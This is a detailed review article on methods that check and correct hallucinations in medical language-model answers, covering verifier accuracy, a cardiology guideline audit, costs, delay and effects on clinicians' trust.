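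The team tested VeReaFine on 500 medical questions from a competition and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B alone and with M1-32B, a medical model more than four times as large. The table shows recall, which measures how much of the reference answer a response contains. Each figure is the 75th percentile, meaning the top quarter of responses scored at least that high.

| Question type | Qwen2.5-7B alone | VeReaFine | M1-32B |
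|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.338 |
| Explain why a short answer is wrong | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Several reasoning steps | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Find the fault in a chain of steps | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.387 |

VeReaFine beat the plain model on every type of question and matched or beat the larger model on three types. But its evaluation did not measure how often it hallucinated. Recall does not capture this, because adding an invented trial to a response that contains the whole reference answer would not lower its recall.

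The comparison also can't separate the verifier's effect from the search's, because neither baseline retrieved any passages. Phasook and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the competition allowed only three entries. Giving Qwen the first ten retrieved passages, without the verifier, might have produced much of the gain.

On questions about faulty reasoning, the share of steps that the system correctly identified rose from 50.8% to 75.1%. The share it missed therefore fell by 24 percentage points, or about half. In their abstract, Phasook and colleagues report a 26% reduction in these errors, which matches neither figure.

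They also argue that extra rounds cannot make an answer less factual. That conclusion depends on the verifier's corrections doing no harm overall, and the earlier example of a poor rewriter shows that this is not guaranteed.

### Checking the evidence before the answer

In *MedTrust-RAG*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025) move the check to before an answer is chosen. Their verifier reads up to 32 retrieved documents and writes a short chain of reasoning with a citation for each statement. If the documents are inadequate, it lists what is missing and the system searches again. A second model chooses the answer only after the verifier has produced acceptable reasoning.

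But after three failed rounds, the second model answers from memory, so the questions with the weakest evidence get the least protection against hallucination, as in ReGraM's LLM-GUESS mode.

The team trained the verifier, not the model that gives the final answer, on more than 17,000 examples. Good examples were cited reasoning that led the answering model to the correct option, or a justified statement that the evidence was insufficient. Bad examples had one of four faults: reasoning that the documents did not support, an unnecessary refusal, a missing fact, or a citation to the wrong document. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of good and bad responses to the same question and tries to reduce this quantity:

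> loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) ÷ P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) ÷ P₀(bad))])

P is the probability the model assigns to a response during training, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training reacts to a difference. The loss falls when the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

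The "verified" examples could contain false claims because the team kept any reasoning that led to the right option. For example, a claim that prasugrel is safe at any age could pass if the question was only about what the drug prevents.

The main results are accuracy scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives averages, and the averages for the reduced versions were calculated from the published scores.

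| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54.4% | 66.5% |
| Standard retrieval | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Best competing retrieval method | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| MedTrust-RAG without training or repeated search | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| With repeated search only | 60.6% | 70.0% |
| With training only | 62.0% | 71.3% |
| Full MedTrust-RAG | 64.1% | 72.6% |

The full system beat the best competing method by 2.7 points with Llama and 2.4 with Qwen. An untrained version that checked evidence and searched repeatedly did no better than the best competitor, and with Llama it scored slightly below standard retrieval. The gain therefore depended on training the model to verify evidence well.

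Ning and colleagues measured hallucination separately. On MedQA, training reduced the rate of reasoning that the cited documents did not support from 57.9% to 43.0%, which is still high. The team measured this with a language-inference model that they had also used to select bad training examples, so the verifier may partly have learned to score well with that model.

### Adding a knowledge graph to the text check

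Retrieved text can support a dangerous claim if the passage leaves out a warning. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, give the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, but a passage about aspirin and fever may not mention it. MedRAGChecker therefore combines a text check with a score from a knowledge graph. It labels claims but does not rewrite them, so a developer would have to add the correction step.

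The system stores each claim as a triplet whose relation can contain free text. The splitter is instructed to keep conditions there, as in ("Drug A", "reduces X when", "taken with food"). The prasugrel claim could keep its age limit in the same way. However, free-text relations are harder to match to a graph, and a claim the system cannot match gets only the text check.

Three small models trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts judge the text. Together they process a claim in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for GPT-4.1. They reproduced its verdicts well when the passages neither supported nor contradicted a claim (F1 of 95.0), but poorly when the passages contradicted it (41.3).

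The graph affects the result only if the text check gives a claim more than 0.7 and the graph gives it less than 0.3. The system then combines the two scores:

> combined score = σ(β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score))

The logit of a score p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), σ is the inverse of the logit, and β is the weight on the text. For the aspirin claim, the text score is 0.93 and the graph score is 0.05. Ji and colleagues give a combined score of 0.18, so the system rejects the claim, which is their main example of a caught error. But with their recommended weight of 0.7, the formula gives 0.72, which is above their recommended threshold of 0.5, so the system would accept the claim. Getting 0.18 requires a weight of about 0.26.

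Two graphs were tested on the same answers. DRKG, built for finding new uses for drugs, covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The "hallucination rate" is the share of claims that the system labelled contradicted. The last column is recalculated for the three answering models in the main comparison.

| Evidence | Published rate | Rate for the three main models |
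|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Text and DRKG | 34.2% | 21.1% |
| Text and BioPortal | 25.2% | 15.0% |

The first two published rates match the paper's detailed scores only if they include a fourth model, which the team excluded from the main comparison because its claims were unusable. Without that model, DRKG raised the rate by about one point instead of five. DRKG also halved the rate for one model and nearly doubled it for another, so poor coverage alone doesn't explain the results.

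The answers were the same, so a lower rate here means that the checker flagged fewer claims, which is good only if the flags it dropped were wrong. To test this, annotators judged 86 claims on which the text-only and combined verdicts differed. They reportedly agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These percentages add up to more than 100, but a human label can match at most one of two differing verdicts, so the team must have calculated them on some other set of claims.

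The annotators also had to judge claims from the retrieved passages alone. If a passage omitted the warning about Reye's syndrome, they would have to label it as supporting the aspirin claim. The test would then count the graph's most valuable correction as a mistake.

### Fixed rules for numbers, negation and dates

Changing one digit can make a dose dangerous while barely altering the wording of a sentence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) check such details with fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement. Their system compares summaries of hospital stays with the patient's records. It breaks both texts into propositions, each made up of an entity, an attribute, a value and a time.

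For each proposition in the summary, a program finds the most similar one in the record. It then applies a series of checks, including these:

- **Numbers:** the summary gives creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, as 1.2 mg/dL, but the record has 2.1.
- **Negation:** the summary states that the patient received no antibiotics, but the record lists three days of them.
- **Time:** the summary has a fever ending before discharge, but in the record it lasted until discharge.
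- **Omission:** the record includes an important treatment that the summary leaves out.

A language-model verifier can miss the first three because the claim and the retrieved passage are about the same subject and share most of their words. In a second version of the aspirin example from Ji and colleagues, the retrieved passage warned readers to avoid the drug, but the text checker still gave the claim a score of 0.93. A rule that compares negation in the two texts will always detect a warning that contains one of its cue words, but "avoid" is not among the cue words that Zeba and colleagues list as examples.

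Claim-by-claim checking misses omissions because the verifier checks only statements that appear in the answer. Checking whether the summary includes each fact in the record can reveal what was left out.

Zeba and colleagues tested the rules on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries. The table shows the results, with the numbers of rejected propositions calculated from the published rates.

| | Supported by the record | Not supported |
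|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rules | 2,340 | 288 |
| Rejected by the rules | 502 | 656 |

The rules wrongly accepted 30.5% of the unsupported propositions and wrongly rejected 17.7% of the supported ones. 43% of the propositions they rejected were correct. Fixed rules can be inaccurate even though they give the same verdict every time and let a developer see which rule failed.

The team also report that removing the number check lowered recall, the share of supported propositions that the system accepted, from 82.3% to 65.6%. This conflicts with the described design. The system rejects any proposition that fails a check, so removing one should raise recall or leave it unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show how much the number check contributes. The team also didn't run a language-model verifier on the same propositions, so the case for rules rests more on how they work than on a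 measured advantage.

Rules are also harder to apply to guidelines than to a patient's record. A record contains one creatinine result for a given time, but prescribing information contains several prasugrel doses, and the correct one depends on the patient's age and weight. A program that compares 10 mg with the wrong paragraph will find a match even if that dose is wrong for the patient. The number check also rejects any difference in units, so it would flag an HbA1c of 53 millimoles per mole against a guideline's 7%, although the two are equivalent. Developers can add conversions and conditions, but they have to write each one in advance, and the system only flags errors, which a person or another model still has to correct.

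## How often the verifier and its corrections are wrong: an audit in cardiology

Most tests of claim-checking systems treat the verifier's verdict on each claim as correct. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid instead reviewed by hand every claim their verifier rejected on its first check, to decide whether the rejection was right. They also tracked how the corrections changed each claim, and had a doctor look for errors among the claims the verifier had accepted.

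### How the audit worked

The team prepared 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines, which cover heart valve disease, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat), diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. 100 of the questions describe a patient, and the other 60 ask for a fact such as a threshold. A practising internist reviewed and approved them all. The system worked as in the prasugrel example. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory. The team instructed it to give specific thresholds and not to hedge, because vague wording can hide an error. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answer into claims, compared each one with five retrieved guideline passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, and GPT-4.1-mini split and checked the new version,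 for up to three rounds.

The system corrects only claims it labels "refuted" and leaves unverifiable claims in the answer. It labels statements about the individual patient unverifiable without checking them, so it doesn't test whether the advice suits the patient.

The team compared four ways of searching the guidelines. The first kept each table whole, and the second cut tables into single recommendations or rows. The third added a filter that limited the search to the right guideline, and the fourth also limited it to the right section. Three runs of each produced 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same draft, so one error in a draft could count up to four times.

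### Fewer than half of the rejections were right

The verifier rejected 606 claims on the first check. The auditors sorted them into four groups:

| What the auditors found | Rejected claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a confirmed hallucination) | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline (a verifier error) | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim is right according to another source, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
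| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

The verifier's precision, the share of its rejections that were confirmed hallucinations, ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four set-ups. Anyone who trusted the verifier would therefore have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were. This measure is slightly too strict, because a claim from an outdated guideline can also mislead a patient, as the aspirin advice in the first example would. Counting all 37 version mismatches as correct rejections raises overall precision to 53.0%.

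The verifier had low precision even though it rarely rejected correct claims. It accepted 14,274 claims, nearly all of them correct, and wrongly rejected 235, less than 2% of the correct claims it judged. As in the earlier arithmetic for a strong generator, the drafts contained so few errors that even this low rate produced almost as many false rejections as correct rejections.

Many of the 606 rejections were repeats. Grouping them leaves 160 different claims, of which only 59 (36.9%) were confirmed hallucinations. Hallucinations made up 56.4% of the claims rejected under all four set-ups, compared with 26.0% of those rejected under only one. A system could therefore act only when at least three set-ups reject a claim, but it would then miss 21 of the 59 hallucinations and still be wrong about half the time.

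Restricting the search to the right section gave the highest precision, 50.6%, compared with 44.7% for whole tables with no filter. Each set-up had about 150 rejections, so chance could easily produce that difference. The filter also used the section from which the team had written each question. Patients usually wouldn't know which section to search, though a doctor might.

The 59 errors were mostly small departures from the guideline:

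| Type of error | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A shifted number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Invented attribution to a part of the guideline | 6 | 10.2% |

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the model distorts facts it has learned more often than it invents them. But the list includes only errors that the verifier rejected at least once, so it would underrepresent any type of error that the verifier usually misses.

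### How many errors the verifier missed

Recall is the share of all errors that the verifier catches, so calculating it requires a full list of errors. The auditors labelled only rejected claims, so their list omits any error that the verifier accepted in every set-up and every run. Counting such errors would lower the measured recall. The four set-ups together caught all 59 errors on the list, but this result was guaranteed because the list included only errors that the verifier had rejected at least once.

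On average, a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the errors on that list, depending on the set-up, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. In each set-up, only about 12% of the errors found were caught in all three runs. The team attributes this to random variation in the models and recommends running the system three times.

These figures mix variation in the drafts with variation in the verifier. GPT-5.4 appears to have written a new draft for each run, so if the second run didn't reject an error found in the first, the verifier may have overlooked it or the second draft may never have contained it. Counting both cases as misses makes the verifier look worse than it was and the extra runs look more useful. Checking one draft three times would have measured the verifier's consistency. A reader also receives only one answer, so finding a wrong threshold in the second draft helps that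 reader only if the system goes back and compares the two drafts.

To look for errors outside the list, the team drew 300 claims that the verifier had labelled supported and gave them to a second verifier, GPT-5.4. It disputed 11. The internist then judged all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), as were two of the 89 undisputed ones (2.2%). Because the sample contained far more disputed claims than normal, the team weighted the two groups by their real sizes:

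> error rate = (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

At this rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 452 undetected errors (95% confidence interval 95 to 963). The verifier caught 284 errors, which would mean it found about 39% of those in the drafts, with a range of 23% to 75% across the confidence interval. The sample excluded claims labelled unverifiable, so the number of errors among those is unknown.

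The five errors the internist found were all minor in form. Two answers defined a fast atrial rhythm as starting at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another excluded 130 from a blood-pressure target range that includes it. One widened the group of patients who could safely exercise, and one raised a recommendation from "should be considered" to the strongest grade. Masimov and colleagues point out that comparing numbers and recommendation verbs with the guideline would have caught four of the five. The fixed rules described earlier make such comparisons, but when those rules were tested, they also rejected many correct statements.

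### How a correct claim becomes a wrong one

A false rejection does more damage in a revision loop than in a simple gate, which would only delete the claim. The audit reports totals, not individual claims, so this example is invented.

Apixaban is a drug that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. Doctors lower it to 2.5 mg if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having raised blood creatinine.

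1. The draft contains a correct claim: "An 80-year-old with normal weight and kidney function should take 5 mg of apixaban twice a day."
2. The search finds the right passage, which lists the three criteria.
3. The verifier notices "80 years or over" but overlooks "at least two". It labels the claim refuted and gives the reason that patients of 80 need the lower dose.
4. The rewriter receives the claim and this reason, with an instruction to fix the problem and leave everything else alone. It changes the dose to 2.5 mg.
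5. The verifier compares the new claim with the same passage, misreads it in the same way, and accepts the claim.

The loop has now converged on an answer that would leave the patient with too little protection against stroke. A better rewriter might have left the claim unchanged, but the prompt instructed it to fix the claim, and the verifier's reason read like a guideline.

The outcomes in the audit show how common such damage was. This table follows the 59 confirmed errors and the 75 different claims that were correct but that the verifier rejected by mistake:

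| How the claim ended | Real errors | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened into something easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged despite the rejection | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected when the rounds ran out | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The loop fixed 38 errors but turned 15 correct claims into errors. It also weakened 17 correct claims, which is safer than making them wrong but leaves the reader with less information. It weakened another 11 claims that were right according to other sources, because the ESC guidelines did not contain the evidence for them.

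After the last round, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier rejected. Of these, 27 were correct. The other 49 were errors: 26 original hallucinations that the loop never fixed, 17 errors that correction had introduced, three outdated claims and three new errors. Correction therefore introduced 35% of these 49 errors.

Harmful corrections may cause a larger share of the errors than the 17 of 49 counted here. The 49 include only claims that the verifier was still rejecting, and in the apixaban example it accepted the wrong dose. The audit links 44 of the 606 rejections to harmful corrections, so the verifier may have accepted the other 27 or so in their new, wrong form.

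The loops converged in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the set-up, but those figures include loops in which the verifier accepted a weakened claim or a new error, as in the apixaban example.

### Whether errors fell by an order of magnitude

The headline result is that checking and correction reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 confirmed hallucinations to 32 final answers with a genuine error, or 1.7% of all answers. The first number counts claims and the second counts answers, and one answer can contain several wrong claims. The table shows how the result changes with consistent units, and then with the estimated errors among accepted claims:

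| What is counted | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 284 claims | 32 answers | 89% |
| Rejected claims that were wrong | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| The same, plus errors the verifier accepted | about 736 | about 501 | about 32% |

The second row still shows a large improvement, nearly sixfold, from 284 to 49. It slightly understates the improvement, because the 49 include three outdated claims while the 284 leave out the 37 version mismatches. With those included, the count falls from 321 to 49, or by 85%.

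The third row matters most to a reader, who sees every claim in the answer, not only those the verifier rejected. It adds 452 to both counts, assuming that errors accepted on the first check stayed in the answer. Some probably disappeared when GPT-5.4 rewrote an answer for another reason, and harmful corrections probably added others. Across the confidence interval, the reduction ranges from 19% to 62%.

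The 1.7% figure for final answers has the same gap. Answers contained an average of 7.4 accepted claims. If 3.2% of these claims were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 21% of answers would contain at least one error (interval about 5% to 40%). The share would be lower if errors clustered in difficult questions, and many errors would be minor, such as a difference between 170 and 175 beats per minute. Even so, the audit is not good evidence that only 1.7% of answers contained an error.

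### Agreement between two verifiers

The second verifier also judged the 606 rejected claims, using the same prompt and the same passages as the first. Over all 906 claims, the two models agreed 74.2% of the time on whether to reject. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

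The first verifier rejected 66.9% of the 906 claims and the second rejected 43.5%. By chance alone, verifiers with those rates would both reject 29.1% of the claims and both accept 18.7%, so they would agree on 47.8%. These two agreed on 74.17%, so kappa is (0.7417 − 0.4780) ÷ (1 − 0.4780) = 0.505, which is moderate agreement on a widely used scale.

Rejected claims made up two thirds of this sample but about 4% of the first-pass verdicts in the experiment. Reweighting the results to match the experiment's rejection rate gives raw agreement of about 95% but a kappa of about 0.48. Two verifiers can agree on nearly all claims, because most are plainly correct, and still often disagree about which ones to reject.

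Doctors do not agree much better on a similar task. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two experts and a language model judged whether published reviews of medical evidence supported statements written by AI systems. Kappa was 0.519 between the experts and averaged 0.512 between an expert and the model. The study used three labels instead of two, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that part of the disagreement arises because the judgement is difficult.

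In the cardiology test, a second verifier agreed with the first on 234 of the 284 rejections that were real hallucinations and on 149 of the other 322. Acting only when both models reject a claim would raise precision from 46.9% to 61.1%, but would miss 50 real hallucinations that the first verifier caught.

It would help less with the errors that the first verifier accepted. Masimov and colleagues note that the second verifier had refuted three of the five wrong claims in the internist's sample, and suggest that using both could intercept most of the remaining errors. But that sample included every disputed claim and under a third of the undisputed ones. After weighting to correct for this, disputed claims contain only about a third of the accepted errors, and the other two thirds are in claims that neither model questioned. Sending the disputed claims to a doctor would still be efficient,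 since they make up 3.7% of accepted claims and are wrong 12 times as often as the rest.

The second verifier was also GPT-5.4, the model that wrote the drafts, so it may get the same facts wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this problem using questions about medical images. All six models tested were more likely to accept wrong answers that they had produced themselves, even after adjusting for each model's general tendency to accept answers. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, the wrong acceptances accumulated. A model from another company might therefore have disputed more of the accepted claims in the cardiology test.

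### How far to trust the reference labels

All these rates depend on the people who decided which claims were wrong. In the cardiology audit, one internist judged the accepted claims and reviewed the 62 different claims that the auditors had provisionally labelled as hallucinations, moving three of them to another group. The published method describes no such review of the 235 verifier errors, and the second verifier also rejected 113 of those claims. Either both models or the auditors may have misread the guideline. If all 113 rejections were right, precision would be 65.5%.

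Clinicians' labels can change a lot when more clinicians review them. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy from MedExpert, a dataset in which clinicians had marked 225 sentences as false. Five clinicians re-examined those sentences and agreed that 86 were false. They could see the votes and reasoning of six language-model verifiers, which may have influenced their judgments.

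Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found the opposite problem, that annotators miss many errors. Medical professionals, students, AI researchers and GPT-5 first searched chatbot answers on cystic fibrosis and childhood infections for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then settled the disagreements. Individual annotators had found only 20% to 21% of the errors upheld in this second stage. When they applied the same procedure to part of MedExpert, experts upheld 78% of the errors that GPT-5 had found in passages the original clinicians had left unmarked. MedExpert's original labels thus seem to include many false alarms and to miss many errors.

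If the internist in the cardiology audit overlooked errors at a similar rate, the figure of 452 would be far too low. The internist probably missed a smaller share, having judged one short claim at a time while the annotators worked through long answers. But with only one reviewer, there is no way to tell how many errors were missed.

A verifier's measured accuracy can also depend heavily on the choice of labels. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 had a precision of 2% when only the errors marked by all the first annotators counted. The same verdicts had a precision of 90% and a recall of 71% to 80% against the final labels. These higher figures somewhat overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because its own findings helped determine which passages the experts reviewed, and the experts read its comments before making their final decision. New runs that had not contributed to the review scored lower.

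Huang and colleagues got much worse results with a newer model. With the best of four search methods, GPT-5.4 found 25.6% of the 86 upheld errors (its recall), and 56.4% of its rejections were right (its precision). Letting it reason for longer used about eight times as many tokens (pieces of text) without finding any more errors. Searching the live web instead of a fixed collection lowered recall to between 15% and 17%. Treating missing or conflicting evidence as a reason to reject raised recall to 55.8% but lowered precision to 47.1%.

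Poor evidence explains part of this. Claude Opus 4.7 graded a sample of the passages found by the best search and rated only 14.5% good on every criterion, such as covering the right patients and clearly supporting or contradicting the claim. A cardiology guideline is a much easier source, because it often contains a single correct number. So the weak recall in the cardiology audit may not be due only to the use of the small GPT-4.1-mini as verifier.

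Checking claims against a patient's own records has produced better results. Chung and colleagues' system matched the clinicians' agreed verdict on 88.8% of the atomic claims in model-written hospital summaries, about as often as the clinicians agreed with one another. But most of those claims were supported, so a verifier could score well while missing many of the unsupported ones, just as the two cardiology verifiers could agree on 95% of claims with a kappa below 0.5.

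The cardiology results also come from one design, with questions from a single specialty and only OpenAI models writing and checking the answers. GPT-5.4 wrote its drafts without seeing the guidelines, which let the team study hallucinations as they occur naturally. A system that retrieves the guideline before writing would probably make fewer errors, so an even larger share of its verifier's rejections could be mistakes.

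## Costs, delay and the effect on clinicians' trust

A checked answer costs more than an unchecked one because the verifier has to judge every claim, including the many that were right from the start. For systems that check written claims, the cost is roughly:

> cost = D + n × V + k × (R + m × V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the cost of writing the draft.
- n is the number of claims in the draft.
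- V is the cost of one verdict, including the passages that the verifier needs.
- k is the number of revision rounds.
- R is the cost of one rewrite.
- m is the number of claims that the verifier judges again in each round.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims and needs one revision. Suppose also that a rewrite costs as much as a draft, and that each verdict costs 0.4 times as much because the verifier has to read several passages to judge one sentence. If the verifier judges all ten claims again after the rewrite, the total is 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 times the cost of the draft alone. If it judges only the one rejected claim again, the total is 6.4 times the cost of the draft.

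Using a cheaper verifier saves more money than rechecking fewer claims. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the small model that judged the claims cost roughly a twentieth as much as the model that wrote the answers. At that ratio, each verdict costs 0.02 times as much as a draft. With a full recheck, the ten-claim answer costs 2.4 times as much as a draft, compared with 2.2 times for a partial recheck. The full recheck is probably worth the extra money, because the rewriter can introduce errors into sentences that the verifier had already accepted.

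Vladika and colleagues used GPT-4o for every step of their main cancer system. In the September 2026 journal version of their study, they report that checking and rewriting an answer took about ten times as many tokens as the first answer. The first answers had a median of seven facts.

Much of that spending went on answers that did not change. On a test set of 60 questions, 88.3% of the answers were unchanged because the verifier labelled none of their facts false. Experts judged that 10% of the answers had improved, so a hospital would pay to check ten answers for each one that improved. On 40 real tumour-board cases, half of the answers improved. The unchanged answers still gained links to the guidelines.

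Strong models may do as well with self-refine, a cheaper form of self-correction that uses no outside source. The team compared it with fact-checking, and the table shows the scores on AMEGA, a benchmark with 1,337 criteria for how well answers follow medical guidelines.

| Model | First answer | With fact-checking | With self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
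| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Fact-checking scored clearly higher for the two small open models, as did self-refine for GPT-4o. However, a model can raise its score by adding correct points while leaving a false statement in place, so the scores don't show which method removed more hallucinations.

### What the published bills leave out

The whole cardiology study cost $51.82: $35.42 for running the system, $10.06 for building the question set, and $6.34 for the second verifier. Each question cost 19.8 cents for 12 checked answers, or 1.65 cents per answer. The four search set-ups shared each draft and its list of claims, so using one set-up alone would cost somewhat more than 1.65 cents per answer, but less than the 6.6 cents that all four cost together. The experiment used over 63 million input tokens, or about 33,000 per checked answer, mostly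 for splitting and judging claims.

These are the model suppliers' charges and exclude people's work. The team encoded the tables, figures and boxes of four guidelines by hand and checked them against the original documents. Together with the prose, these produced 627 records. If each record took five minutes to prepare, the work would take 52 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost about $2,600, or 50 times the study's whole bill. That adds 26 cents to each answer if spread over 10,000 answers, far more than the check itself costs, and a quarter of a cent if spread over a million.

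Triplet systems also require one-off setup work. Lee and colleagues write that ReGraM achieves its gains "without task-specific fine-tuning", but they had to train its reviewer and prepare the synonyms, relation descriptions and weights.

A trained reviewer costs more to keep current than a collection of documents. When a guideline changes, the operator of a claim-checking system replaces the old records, and the next check uses the new ones. The developer of a triplet system has to update the graph, retrain the embeddings and the reviewer, and measure the error rates again. Vladika and colleagues add that medical chatbots with retrieval may count as Class IIa devices under European law, which would make certification a further expense.

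### How long the reader waits

Lee and colleagues measured the average time per question for both triplet systems:

| Question format | KGARevion | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.85 seconds | 1.00 second |
| Short answer | 3.26 seconds | 3.90 seconds |

The paper lists a 46% reduction in delay among its main contributions, but this applies only to multiple-choice questions. Short answers, which are closer to what a patient needs, took 20% longer than with KGARevion. The paper attributes the increase to verification, but KGARevion also has a reviewer, so answering sub-questions separately may be part of the cause. Neither system's time is compared with plain Llama's, so the figures don't show how much delay the checking adds.

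One second is also surprisingly quick, because a question with three parts needs at least six model calls in sequence: one to classify it, one to split it, three to answer the parts and one to combine the answers. If the average comes from processing many questions at once, a single user would wait longer than a second.

In claim checking, the number of rounds affects the wait more than the number of claims does, because a program can request all the verdicts at once. Suppose a draft and a rewrite take five seconds each, and a verdict takes 2.1 seconds, the time GPT-4.1 needed per claim in the MedRAGChecker tests. If ten claims are checked in the draft and again in the rewrite, the whole process takes 52 seconds when the verifier judges them one after another and about 14 seconds when it judges each set of ten together.

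An ordinary chatbot displays its words as it produces them, but a system that checks each fact before releasing an answer has to hold the answer back until every check is finished. Developers could display the draft immediately and correct it later, but a reader might then act on a wrong dose before the correction appears.

### Correct facts that the reader loses

Suppose the woman on metformin has an eGFR of 45 and is due for a CT scan with an iodine-based dye. The draft correctly tells her to stop metformin at the time of the scan and to restart it only after a kidney test. The system's guidelines cover diabetes but not scans, so the verifier finds no support for the claim. A strict gate would delete it, and a rewriter might weaken it to "tell the scan team about your medicines".

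She may then keep taking the tablets. If the dye damages her kidneys, the drug can build up in her blood. The final answer contains no false statement, so a count of hallucinations would record it as a success.

In the cardiology audit, the loop fixed 38 different errors but weakened or falsified 43 different correct claims. The verifier rejected each error more often than each correct claim, so weighting by rejection frequency gives a better balance per answer, roughly 180 repairs to 130 losses. Neither count reflects how important each claim is, though a vague sentence about exercise does less harm than a missing instruction about a scan.

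Judgements of whole answers look better for checking. Vladika and colleagues' raters compared each first answer with the corrected one:

| Questions | Improved | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour-board cases | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 7.7% | 3% |

The team attribute the damage to poorly matched passages and to errors introduced during correction. The sets are small, and the neurology figures amount to about five better answers and two worse. The tumour-board result is stronger, with 20 better answers and three worse, although only one person, working under a supervisor, rated those cases.

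ReGraM may lose content in a similar way. Lee and colleagues write that its reviewer may make it "under-answer" when the graph has little evidence.

### Whether trust rises for the right answers

Clinicians trust recommendations much more when they can see each claim beside its source. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust in cancer treatment advice. Splitting the advice into claims with links to guidelines raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size (the difference between the average ratings divided by their spread) was 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for traditional ways of explaining the advice.

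More trust is an improvement only when the recommendation is correct. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are correct and that trust rises equally for all of them. Clinicians would then trust 60 of the correct ones instead of 24, but also about seven of the wrong ones instead of about three. A useful check would raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in wrong ones.

The trial's abstract gives one overall increase in trust, without separate figures for correct and incorrect advice. The trial is therefore evidence that the format persuades clinicians, but it does not show whether the format helps them tell good advice from bad. Vladika and colleagues, six of whom also co-authored the trial, cite it as evidence on trustworthiness. But their verifier caught only 46% of the false facts in tumour-board cases, and the format may also raise clinicians' trust in those it missed.

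*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies on other kinds of medical AI, gives reason to expect this. It found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much. Links to guideline passages protect patients only if busy clinicians open them and the passages apply to the patient being treated.

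### How well physicians notice errors

Doctors often follow wrong advice from a language model even after training in how such models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for one of the two groups. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

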